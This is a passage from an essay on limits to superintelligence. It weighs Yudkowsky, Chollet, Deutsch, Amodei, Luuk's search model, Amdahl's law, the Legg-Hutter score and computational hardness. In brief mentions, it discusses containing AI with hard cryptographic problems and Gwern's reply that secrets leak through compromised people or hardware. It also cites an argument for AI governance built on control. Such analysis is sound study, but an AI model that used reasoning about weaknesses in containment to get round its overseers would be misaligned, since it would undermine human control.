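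Yudkowsky objects more generally that although mathematics shows a mind needs some experience to solve a particular problem, this doesn't mean that it needs a lot, or that getting it takes thirty years rather than three days. Kelly and Pinker don't estimate how much experience any particular discovery would take. Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery significantly, and rejects only the idea of instant results. He and the more careful believers therefore disagree about how long discoveries would take, and neither essay contains a calculation that could settle it.

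### Intelligence in culture and tools

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, made a broader case in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet believes that every intelligence fits a particular situation. For example, a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He supports this view with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems.

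Yudkowsky replies that "all possible problems" includes worlds with no patterns at all, and we don't live in one. He illustrates this with a rule that Laplace used for predicting coin flips when nobody knows whether the coin is fair. After M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives a probability of five sixths for heads on the next flip. If a coin lands heads 73 percent of the time, always predicting 73 percent works best. Laplace's rule does almost as well after a couple of hundred flips, and it can also learn the bias of any other coin. But if the flips keep repeating the pattern heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on one third for heads, while a person notices the pattern and predicts every flip.

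Some methods therefore work in more of the situations that occur in practice than others do, and one can rank them without giving every conceivable problem equal weight. A person ranks above Laplace's rule, but the ranking is too rough to determine whether a squirrel belongs above an octopus.

Chollet's argument about culture is harder to answer. It goes roughly like this:

1. A human brain achieves little by itself. Children who grow up without human company never develop normal human intelligence, and a gifted person 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read.
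2. Modern people can do more because of the books, mathematics, tools and institutions that billions of others have built up over thousands of years.
3. An AI with a superhuman brain would depend on that civilisation too.
4. It could therefore contribute to progress, but it couldn't leave everybody else behind.

Chollet adds that people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world, and that science has progressed at a steady rate even though scientists constantly improve their own tools. He estimates that physicists achieved about as much between 1900 and 1950 as in the next fifty years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly attribute human power more to technology than to biological intelligence.

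Yudkowsky's best counterexample is the board game Go. People had built up knowledge of the game over many generations, and no beginner could have rediscovered all of it alone. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero started with no human games, played against itself for three days and became far better than any human. He also mentions a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people coordinating online with help from four chess masters. Adding more people doesn't help much when they can exchange ideas only by talking and writing.

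Both examples are games, which is a serious limitation. AlphaGo Zero had the complete rules and could determine the winner within moments, so it could generate as much experience as it needed. A program can't learn to treat a disease by simulating millions of cases in the same way, because nobody has a complete set of rules for the human body.

Yudkowsky points out that Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than anybody else's or ten thousand times faster. Humans all have nearly the same brain, so we can't infer much from their differences about what a very different mind could do. He agrees with Chollet that science has recently progressed at a steady rate, but he blames bureaucracy. He thinks researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster would still make AI progress much faster, perhaps by a factor of fifty, though that number is a guess.

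The simplest answer to the argument from culture is that an AI can use culture too, since anything people have written down is available to it almost immediately. But a lot of what makes a civilisation capable isn't written down, such as a technician's feel for a delicate instrument or the working relationships between a factory and its suppliers. An AI would have to learn those things from people or do without them.

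### Are people already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch reaches a similar conclusion from a much more flattering view of human beings. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. A simple calculator can do only a few things, but a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks human minds crossed a similar threshold for explanation. If he is right, no other mind could understand something that would always be beyond us. It could only be faster or have more memory, and people can improve both with technology.

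One of Yudkowsky's examples fits this view well. He says that somebody in 1517 who saw the design of a modern air conditioner wouldn't recognise it as a way of cooling a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. Yudkowsky uses the example to show how mysterious a smarter mind's plans might look. Deutsch could reply that the person lacked knowledge that a patient teacher could have supplied.

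The weakness in Deutsch's argument is the condition "given enough time and memory". Kelly, who doubts that AI will think as humans do, observes that all computers are equivalent only if one ignores time, which in the real world can be a matter of life and death. If an AI found an explanation in a day that would take people a thousand years, their ability to find it eventually would be of little practical help. Deutsch's argument would rule out a mind with a fundamentally different kind of understanding. It would not rule out Bostrom's speed superintelligence or collective superintelligence, or Aaronson's sped-up Einstein, because none of these requires a different kind of understanding. Nor has anybody proved that human minds are universal in this sense.

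### The argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go much further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). They think even human-level AI is impossible, and that superintelligence must therefore be impossible too. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument, which in shortened form is:

1. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
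2. To do this, engineers would need a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
3. The brain is a complex system, and it is mathematically impossible to model complex systems well enough to predict them.
4. Human-level AI is therefore impossible.

They call a system complex if its behaviour depends on more than its last few steps and if averages over time and space lose essential information about it. Statistics about such a system's past are so a poor guide to its future. They count human language and the turbulent flow of a liquid as complex systems.

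William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, argues that engineers don't have to emulate a brain. An emulation works in exactly the same way as the original, while a simulation, as he uses the word, only has to produce the same results. For example, two programs can sort the same list by different methods. Simulation is enough for most AI researchers, and the result only has to fall within the range of human ability.

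Rapaport also finds that Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of impossibility like the mathematical proof that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They show that existing mathematics can't fully model complex systems, and cite eminent physicists who doubted that anybody would find new mathematics that could. Rapaport notes that people before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about the mathematics of motion.

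An AI also doesn't need perfect predictions. People drive and talk using very incomplete models of a complicated world, and they make mistakes. A self-driving car would be worth having if it had fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even if it still had some. This is Rapaport's most damaging objection, because an argument that requires perfection would also rule out human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger argument when they say that errors in a model of a complex system can grow exponentially. Such errors are typical of chaotic systems and could prevent any mind from predicting some things far ahead. That would limit what a superintelligence could foresee, but it has little to do with whether one could exist.

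### What the progress of 2025 and 2026 has changed

Several of these critics also made claims about what AI systems could do that now look wrong. Pinker wrote that AI worked only on problems that required no abstract or step-by-step reasoning, and that each system was an "idiot savant" with little ability to handle problems outside its design. In 2022 he added that nobody was using GPT-3, an early language model, to answer their email or write a legal brief except as a demonstration. People now routinely use a single language model to do both and to write software. The AI-written proofs that Genewein and colleagues describe are hard to reconcile with Pinker's claim about reasoning.

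Kelly's rule that a generalist can't outperform specialists has also become much less convincing. General language models now translate, summarise and answer questions, tasks that used to need separate programs. A dedicated chess program may still play better chess, but a general system can run that program.

Landgrebe and Smith argued that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Rapaport remarked in July 2023 that ChatGPT arguably already responded this way, and its successors have made Landgrebe and Smith's claim even harder to defend.

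Language models owe most of their ability to text that people wrote, which supports Chollet's view that much of human intelligence is in culture. But this also undermines his conclusion, because it shows how quickly a machine can absorb that culture. According to the description of his interview on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, Chollet thinks language models will never be truly intelligent, but other kinds of AI might be.

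People who build AI still disagree about the concept of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called it "complete BS" in late 2025, and Hassabis replied that he was "just plain incorrect", The Decoder reported. LeCun thinks evolution made human intelligence highly specialised, and that we can't see our own blind spots. But he doesn't predict that machines will stay below us. A paper he co-wrote proposes replacing AGI as the field's goal with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", according to The Decoder. In January 2026 he told an audience in Davos that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence, because "we need the real world", Fortune reported. His new company hopes to build AI that learns from video instead.

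Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to be superhuman at many things, so recent progress doesn't refute them. Showing that they are wrong about the remaining gaps would take a system that outperforms people in every area, including manual dexterity and making sense of everyday scenes.

It has also done little to test the argument about experiments. The most impressive results have come in mathematics and software, where a computer can often check an answer within seconds. Kelly and Pinker were writing about questions that scientists can answer only by experimenting with colliders, living cells or patients. An AI that proves a hundred theorems may be very useful to a cancer laboratory, but we can't tell from the theorems how many of the laboratory's experiments it could do without.

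## The case that intelligence pays until something else runs short

Amodei holds a position between Yudkowsky's and Kelly's, in which intelligence achieves a great deal until it runs into a bottleneck. He rejects the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world within seconds or days, because he thinks it ignores the time needed to build hardware and run biological experiments. He takes seriously the view that data and social factors already limit progress so tightly that smarter minds would add very little, but he rejects it too, saying he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of really smart people would drastically speed up progress.

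### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei borrows the idea of returns to intelligence from economists, who speak of the marginal returns to labour, land or capital. His example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once every plane has a pilot, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. He suggests treating intelligence like the pilots and asking what corresponds to the planes. His own guess has five items:

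- The outside world has its own speed, as Kelly also argued about cells. Each experiment often builds on the last, so a project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration.
- Data can be missing. Like Kelly, Amodei points to particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
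- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.
- Physical laws are final. A chip, for example, can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable.

Amodei expects these constraints to limit AI heavily at first, but most of them to loosen as AI finds ways around them, with only the laws of physics staying fixed. An AI could help build the accelerator, improve the clinical trial system, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals.

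This makes Amodei's position hard to test in general. If an AI ran into a bottleneck, he could say it hadn't had enough time yet. The position becomes a testable forecast only when somebody estimates how long each bottleneck would last, as he tries to do for biology.

### The forecast for biology

He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are new tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing, the gene-editing technique CRISPR and mRNA vaccines. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at ten times the present rate, which is how he arrives at 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

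He has three reasons for thinking that these discoveries need talent. A tiny number of researchers make them, often more than once, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. Successful projects were often small and nobody had considered them promising, so massive funding can't have been the deciding factor.

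Talent was probably scarce in many of these cases, but there are other explanations. Successful scientists get better laboratories and students, which help them succeed again. Discoveries also look more within reach in hindsight than they were, and biologists spent part of those 25 years finding out what the bacterial system did.

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could do 100 years of biology in one year, because he expects an unavoidable delay while researchers run experiments and design equipment. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years' worth in five to ten years, which is at least as high an average rate, because he expects a huge amount of work to go on in parallel. Biologists could make many more discoveries a year without any single experiment becoming faster, as long as they had the laboratories.

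Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months, so researchers need a huge trial to detect the benefit. In a simple trial, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the benefit needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. Amodei thinks a year per drug would fit his forecast, with a few attempts and many drugs in testing at once.

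A larger effect doesn't help as much with ageing, where the result takes decades to appear. Amodei therefore thinks the most important requirement may be a reliable biomarker, a measurement that shows early whether a treatment is slowing ageing. But researchers have to compare a biomarker with how long people live to know that it is reliable.

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would object that Amodei seems to keep his AI near the level of a human genius for a decade. He does expect AI to build better AI, but he thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because other inputs would still limit what it could achieve. This answer assumes that those inputs would limit a much smarter system about as much as a brilliant one. That assumption is plausible for the growth of a cell culture but much less so for the design of a new instrument.

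### What Amodei has said since 2024

Amodei was still defending the middle position in early 2026, in an interview published as Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He expected AI's effects to be "extremely fast, but not instant". Even after an AI invents a cure, a company has to manufacture it, regulators have to approve it, and somebody has to get it to patients. He said that COVID vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and that people are still trying to eradicate polio in remote parts of Africa after 50 years with a vaccine, though he called polio the most difficult case. He guessed that AI might make the economy grow by 10 to 20 percent a year, while the computing power behind it was roughly tripling.

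Anthropic's CEO repeated in September that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, as Mion (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. He went further in a video for investors that Anthropic released on 10 November, before its planned stock-market listing, saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*.

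The dates haven't changed much. His original forecast of five to ten years began with the arrival of powerful AI, which he told Patel he expected in 2026 or 2027. But in 2024 he also wrote that some rare cancers might persist and that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. The reported remarks, which he made while his company was trying to sell shares, omit those qualifications.

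Drug companies are sceptical. NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer’s To Be Cured In 10 Years?* quotes Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, who said that after an evaluation of about 50 AI companies and 10,000 compounds, none had independently produced a working drug. The evaluation covered the tools those companies had, so it doesn't show what the far more capable AI in Amodei's forecast could do. Industry executives also argue that AI can't eliminate laboratory work, animal tests, human trials and regulatory approval, which make up a significant part of a drug's 10 to 12 years of development. Amodei agrees that these steps are necessary, but he and the executives disagree about how much shorter they could become.

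### Six limits on any mind

Genewein and colleagues describe six kinds of limits that no superintelligence could escape. The last column of the table gives a question that each kind leaves open.

| Limitation | What it involves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Signals can't outrun light, erasing information costs energy, and a finite space with finite energy holds a finite amount of information | How close useful technology could come to these bounds |
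| Real time | Weather, organisms, economies and societies run at their own pace, and some are too complex to simulate precisely | How many experiments a good simulation could replace |
| Physical manipulation | Some logically possible arrangements of matter are physically impossible to build, and the others take time, energy and materials | Whether a particular machine is possible, and how long it would take to build |
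| Ignorance | Knowledge is incomplete and every measurement has finite precision, which limits both prediction and control | How much precision a given task needs |
| Complexity | Some problems may need an impractical amount of computation in the worst case | Whether the cases that matter are that hard, or an approximate answer would do |
| Logic | Some questions have no general method of solution, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop | Whether any practical feat depends on such a question |

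The researchers admit that such limits don't easily settle whether a particular feat is possible, such as curing ageing or simulating a full human brain. For example, a signal travelling at the speed of light needs about seven hundredths of a second to reach the far side of the earth, so an AI spread around the planet couldn't coordinate its parts any faster. But nobody can work out from this whether the AI could repair an ageing cell.

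To show that physical limits rule out a cure for ageing, somebody would have to show that the cure needs more computation, finer measurements or better control of molecules than those limits allow. Nobody can do that without knowing what the cure would involve. Examples from nature are more informative. Amodei points out that some turtles live for 200 years, so physics permits an animal to live that long, though it is unclear whether anybody could get a human body to do the same.

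### How much faster could a project go?

Limits on pace are easier to calculate than limits on what is possible. Suppose that thinking takes up a share *s* of a project's total time, and everything else takes up the remaining 1 − *s*. If thinking becomes *k* times faster and nothing else changes, the project takes

*s*/*k* + (1 − *s*)

of its original time. As *k* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and only 1 − *s* is left. Even infinitely fast thinking therefore speeds up the project by at most

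1 / (1 − *s*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and apply it to programs in which only one part can run faster. The share *s* should include only thinking that the rest of the work has to wait for. If a biologist plans the next experiment while a cell culture grows, faster planning saves no time.

Suppose a ten-year project consists of four years of thinking and six years of experiments. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster would do the thinking in about two weeks, and the project would take just over six years. An infinitely fast AI would save only two more weeks, so the speed-up can't exceed 10/6, or about 1.7. Even if thinking took no time, a tenfold speed-up would require it to have filled at least 90 percent of the original schedule, which is hard to believe of a field where one animal experiment can last months. Fast thinking alone therefore can't justify Amodei's forecast.

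Better thinking can do more, because it changes what else the project needs. Suppose the six years consist of twelve six-month experiments, run one after another, and nine of them lead nowhere. The table shows what happens if the AI's thinking takes no time and its planning improves.

| What the AI manages | Experiments | Duration | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| It only thinks faster | 12 in a row | 6 years | 1.7 |
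| It avoids six of the nine dead ends | 6 in a row | 3 years | 3.3 |
| It avoids all nine | 3 in a row | 18 months | 6.7 |
| It also runs the last three at once | 3 together | 6 months | 20 |

The last row is possible only if none of the three experiments depends on another's result. The speed-up has still risen from less than twofold to twentyfold, although the cells grow no faster. Something similar could happen in medicine. Patel reminded Amodei that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work, so an AI that could predict those failures would save years of useless testing.

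The remaining time is the number of experiments that must happen one after another, multiplied by the time each one takes. To go below that, the AI would need a quicker kind of experiment, or a theory good enough to make one of the experiments unnecessary. The bound of 1/(1 − *s*) holds for a mind that is only faster, but not for one that makes better choices.

### Luuk's model of a search

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, tries to measure the value of better choices. Luuk uses the result in a longer argument about what a fast AI catastrophe would require.

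In his model, an agent looks for hypotheses worth testing. A fraction *r* of the candidates are productive, meaning that a test of one leads to progress. The agent's intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β it picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random, which is productive with probability *r*. The chance of picking a productive hypothesis is therefore

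π = β + (1 − β)*r*.

Every test takes the same time whoever chose it, so one agent's speed relative to another's is the ratio of their values of π.

Luuk gives a superintelligent agent a level of 0.9 and a regular agent a level of 0.1. If 5 percent of hypotheses are productive, the superintelligent agent's chance of choosing a productive one is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905 and the regular agent's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, so the superintelligent agent is 6.2 times as fast. If half of the hypotheses are productive, it is only 1.7 times as fast, because even a random choice often works. As productive hypotheses become rarer, the ratio approaches 0.9/0.1 = 9 but never exceeds it.

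He then ran simulations with 100 real hypotheses, some of which an agent could test only after confirming others. Most scenarios also contained useless hypotheses, up to nine for every real one. A test took one unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. In two scenarios, ten important hypotheses also needed approval, so testing each of them took 20 times as long in the digital scenario and five times as long in the physical one. The table shows the average time until the agent had made all the progress it could.

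| Setting | Level 0.1 | Level 0.9 | Level 1.0 | 0.9 compared with 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% known at the start, no useless hypotheses | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 times as fast |
| 70% known at the start, three useless per real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital, 10% known | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical, 10% known | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
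| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

The top two rows show why a large advantage needn't mean rapid progress. When Luuk added useless hypotheses, the stronger agent's advantage rose from 1.8 to 7.5 because the weaker agent became much slower, while the stronger agent's own time hardly changed. In the physical setting, even an agent that always chose perfectly took 902 units of time, about ten times as long as the weaker agent took in the digital setting.

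Luuk also finds that approvals slow the stronger agent proportionally more. In the digital setting, they made the stronger agent 4.9 times slower and the weaker one 1.6 times slower, although the weaker agent lost more time in total, about 56 units against 41. The stronger agent's relative speed advantage shrinks because both agents now spend a lot of time waiting, and the stronger one spends little time on anything else.

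### Where Luuk's cap comes from

The ninefold cap depends on the level Luuk assigned to the weaker agent, 0.1, which he didn't take from any measurement of how scientists choose experiments. With a level of 0.009, the cap is 100-fold, and the stronger agent was up to 55 times as fast in his simulations. With 0.0009, the cap is 1,000-fold, and the stronger agent was up to 82 times as fast.

A deeper problem is that an agent's level stays the same no matter how hard the search is. At level 0.1, it finds the best hypothesis at least one time in ten, whether there are twenty candidates or twenty million. A real scientist would surely do worse with twenty million. If the weaker agent's level fell as the search got harder, the cap would rise. If it fell to zero, there would be no cap. With one productive hypothesis in a million, an agent at 0.9 would then be about 900,000 times as fast as the weaker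 one.

The gap between 0.9 and 1.0 is small for a similar reason. Level 1.0 only means always choosing, from a fixed list, the hypothesis with the largest immediate gain. An agent in this model can't think of a hypothesis that isn't on the list or invent a better way to test one. Luuk concludes from the small gap that more sophisticated thinking would add little, but the model leaves out these kinds of thinking.

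Luuk also assumes a fixed test time, so the roughly hundredfold gap between the digital and physical settings mostly reproduces the numbers he put in. He calls this the model's strongest assumption and accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster. He argues that a new method must itself be tested. That is true, but researchers only have to do that testing once, and they benefit every time they use the method. Ten necessary tests at 100 units of time each take 1,000 units. An AI that spent 300 units on a method that cut each test to 10 would finish in 400.

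We therefore can't use the simulations to estimate how much faster a superintelligence would make science. But they show that a system could be much better than people at choosing experiments and still make slow progress, if the necessary experiments are slow and nobody finds a quicker kind.

### The scarcest input

Economists have more general models of what happens when one input becomes abundant. In a strict weak-link model, the scarcest input determines output. An air force with ten pilots and four single-seat planes can fly only four planes at a time, no matter how many pilots it adds.

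Luuk uses a milder version, in which an agent's impact is the product of its intelligence, its knowledge and its control over the world. He illustrates the need for knowledge with Archimedes, who may have been as brilliant as Einstein but couldn't have discovered relativity because he had no algebraic notation, no calculus and no results from the nineteenth-century experiments on light. If any of the three factors is zero, so is the impact, but more of one can still make up for a shortage of another.

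A standard formula covers both cases and everything in between. If *I* is the amount of intelligence and *P* is the amount of everything physical, output is

*Y* = (*aI*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*P*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where *a* is the weight given to intelligence and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. The table starts with both inputs at 1 and equal weights, so that output is also 1, and then raises intelligence while *P* stays the same.

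| ρ | Output with 100 times the intelligence | Output with unlimited intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| −4 (hard to replace) | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| −1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 (a product, as the limiting case) | 10 | no limit |
| 0.5 (easy to replace) | 30 | no limit |

When ρ is below zero, output levels off however intelligent the system becomes. The row for −1 has the same arithmetic as the speed-up bound when thinking takes up half of the project. Yudkowsky in effect expects a clever enough mind to find substitutes for almost anything it lacks, which corresponds to a high ρ. Kelly's view of ageing research corresponds to a low ρ. Amodei expects ρ to start low and rise as AI finds new methods. Nobody has measured ρ for a mind far above the human level, and it could easily differ between mathematics and medicine.

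The table also keeps *P* fixed, which is realistic over a week but not over twenty years. If planes are scarce and pilots are plentiful, people have a reason to build more planes, and a superintelligence could help design the factories. A shortage therefore limits output only until somebody relieves it, and long-run growth depends on how quickly more laboratories, machines and power stations can be built.

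The amount of thinking can grow much faster than that. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep up Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips. Training that many people takes years. The team thinks a company could probably run 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by giving them priority on its existing computers, or within weeks by installing new ones. These researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data, and in many fields more computers wouldn't make that faster.

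## Does intelligence itself have a ceiling?

Even if a system never ran short of laboratories, data or materials, its intelligence might have a maximum. Under the most general formal definition of intelligence, it certainly does, and the proof takes only a few lines. The proof's implications for real machines are much less clear.

### The Legg-Hutter score and AIXI

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined their score in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They imagine an agent that repeatedly receives an observation and a reward from its environment and responds with an action. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Guessing "one" every time is the best strategy with fair coins, but an intelligent player would eventually notice if the coins were biased and change the guess.

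The score covers every environment that a computer program can describe:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, where the total never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so a complexity of 10 bits gives a weight of 1/1,024 and 20 bits gives about one millionth.

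Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, would get a very low score because it could only play chess. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have produced good results would score higher, since almost every environment has some pattern that such a table can capture.

No agent can score more than 1 on Legg and Hutter's measure, which adds up an agent's weighted rewards across environments. The reward in each environment can't exceed 1, and the weights add up to at most 1 because Legg and Hutter use a code in which no program is the beginning of another.

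Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest score that any agent could. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, starts by giving simpler ones a higher probability, and revises the probabilities after each observation. It then considers every possible future for each action and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Even with that information, the planning would take an impossible amount of computation.

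AIXI can also lose. Genewein and colleagues point out that it does best on average over all computable environments, but not in each one. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a man lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" He hands over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but this time the man shoots them. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive.

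### What a maximum of 1 leaves open

An exam marked out of 100 has a maximum score, but that doesn't show how much there is to know about the subject. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, makes a similar point with chess. A perfect strategy exists, because a player could in principle search every line to the end of the game, though our universe doesn't have the computing power for it. If perfect play has an intelligence of 1 and programs get steadily closer to it, there is no explosion on this scale. But if we measure the same programs by 1/(1 − *I*), where *I* is a program's score on the first scale, a program at 0.9 gets 10, a program at 0.999 gets 1,000, and perfect play gets infinity.

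Hutter finds the original scale more natural. He also warns that a tiny lead near the top might decide which agent survives or gains power, much as a split second decides a race.

No one knows how far people are from the maximum. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the universal intelligence score as a theoretical definition that can't evaluate real agents directly. Legg and Hutter wondered whether some learning programs might come close to humans on it, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Hutter doubts that we are near the top, because he sees no good reason why a series from worms to dogs to humans should end with us, but he can't rule it out.

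The choice of reference computer is also arbitrary. It doesn't change the maximum score of 1, but it may change the ranking of agents below it, because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, reports a proof that for any environment, there is a reference computer that favours it. If that computer described the chosen environment in one bit and needed very long programs for everything else, that environment would decide almost the whole score. Legg and Hutter reply that switching between reasonable computers changes program lengths only by a small constant. But even a ten-bit difference would change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. This problem is a mathematical version of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint about weights.

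The theory is more useful as a guide to how much computing power intelligence requires. Genewein and colleagues note that programs can approximate AIXI and improve as they get more computing power, but that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for linear gains in intelligence. Any practical ceiling would therefore depend on how much computing power is available and how much intelligence it adds.

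### How far computers are from the limits of physics

Three physical limits on computing come up most often:

- Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.
- Bremermann's limit caps processing speed at about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram of computer.
- The Bekenstein bound caps the information in a region of given size and energy. A one-kilogram object with a radius of ten centimetres could hold at most about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.

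Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws about 700 watts, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. If each operation erases a thousand bits, the Landauer minimum is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation, and the chip uses some 240,000 times as much.

The same calculation works for a brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Hutter cites estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, which would make the brain 35 to 350 times as efficient as the chip. It would still use roughly 700 to 7,000 times the minimum energy. These numbers are rough, since nobody knows what counts as one operation in a brain, but they give no sign that physics limits computing to anywhere near the human level. A computer that avoided erasing information could in principle use less energy than Landauer's minimum.

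Bremermann's limit is further away still. If the H100 processes a thousand bits per operation, a kilogram of matter at the limit would be about 10³² times as fast. Such a computer would have to use its entire mass as energy, so we can't use the figure to estimate what engineers could build. Hutter thinks engineering difficulties may stop progress well before any of these limits matter.

### Hard problems

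More computation doesn't help much if problems get harder faster than computers improve. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. If each extra city doubles the work, a much faster computer can handle only a few more cities. Pinker's example of a search through theories has the same limit. Computer scientists know of thousands of such problems, and most believe no method can solve every case efficiently.

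Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory, expects such problems to limit any superintelligence just as they limit people. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) suggests that people who want to contain AI should build their barriers from hard problems, as cryptographers do. He also claims that there is no formal concept of intelligence that anyone could prove theorems about. The Legg-Hutter score is such a concept, though he could fairly reply that it can't be used to test a real system.

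Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, reconstructs the wider argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI* before attacking it. In shortened form:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are hard in this technical sense.
2. An agent can solve hard problems only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards, and these make little difference in the long run.
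5. Superintelligent AI would therefore change little.

Gwern objects to every premise. The proofs of hardness mostly concern exact answers in the worst case, and practical problems seldom require exact answers or solutions to the worst case. Programs have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible. When a problem stays hard, people can often replace it with an easier one. For example, a warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow barcodes on the floor.

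Two agents that face the same mathematical limits can also perform very differently, because complexity theory by design doesn't cover how fast a particular machine runs. Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, notes that robots trying to defeat humanity would only need better rules of thumb than ours.

Cryptography is Adams's strongest example, because cryptographers choose problems that are hard on average and not just in the worst case. Gwern replies that spies rarely attack the mathematics. Hard problems don't protect a secret if the people or equipment around them can be compromised. America's National Security Agency has intercepted computers in the post to plant hardware in them, tapped cables and obtained keys by legal order.

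The technologist Ramez Naam, whom Gwern also criticizes, applied the idea to self-improvement. Suppose that building a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard, and that a team at level 1 can build an AI at level 2. That AI has twice the team's ability, so it can build one at level 2.83. The next two AIs reach levels 3.36 and 3.67, and later ones get closer to 4 but never exceed it.

Naam's model has a ceiling only because he keeps the computing power fixed, as Gwern points out. If ten times the computing power meant ten times the research effort, the ceiling would rise to 40. Gwern's essay argues convincingly against the claim that complexity theory rules out powerful AI, but refuting an argument for small returns to more intelligence doesn't show that the returns are large.

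### What more computing buys

Developers have measured some of these returns. Genewein and colleagues report that the performance of AI models often follows an approximate power law as developers add computation, data and model size. A common form is

error = *E* + *a* × *C*^(−α),

where *C* is the amount of computation and *E*, *a* and α are constants that researchers fit to the results. Halving the second term takes 2^(1/α) times the computation. The last column of the table assumes that effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate.

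| α | Computation needed to halve the second term | Time at tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 7 months |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 1.5 years |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 3 years |
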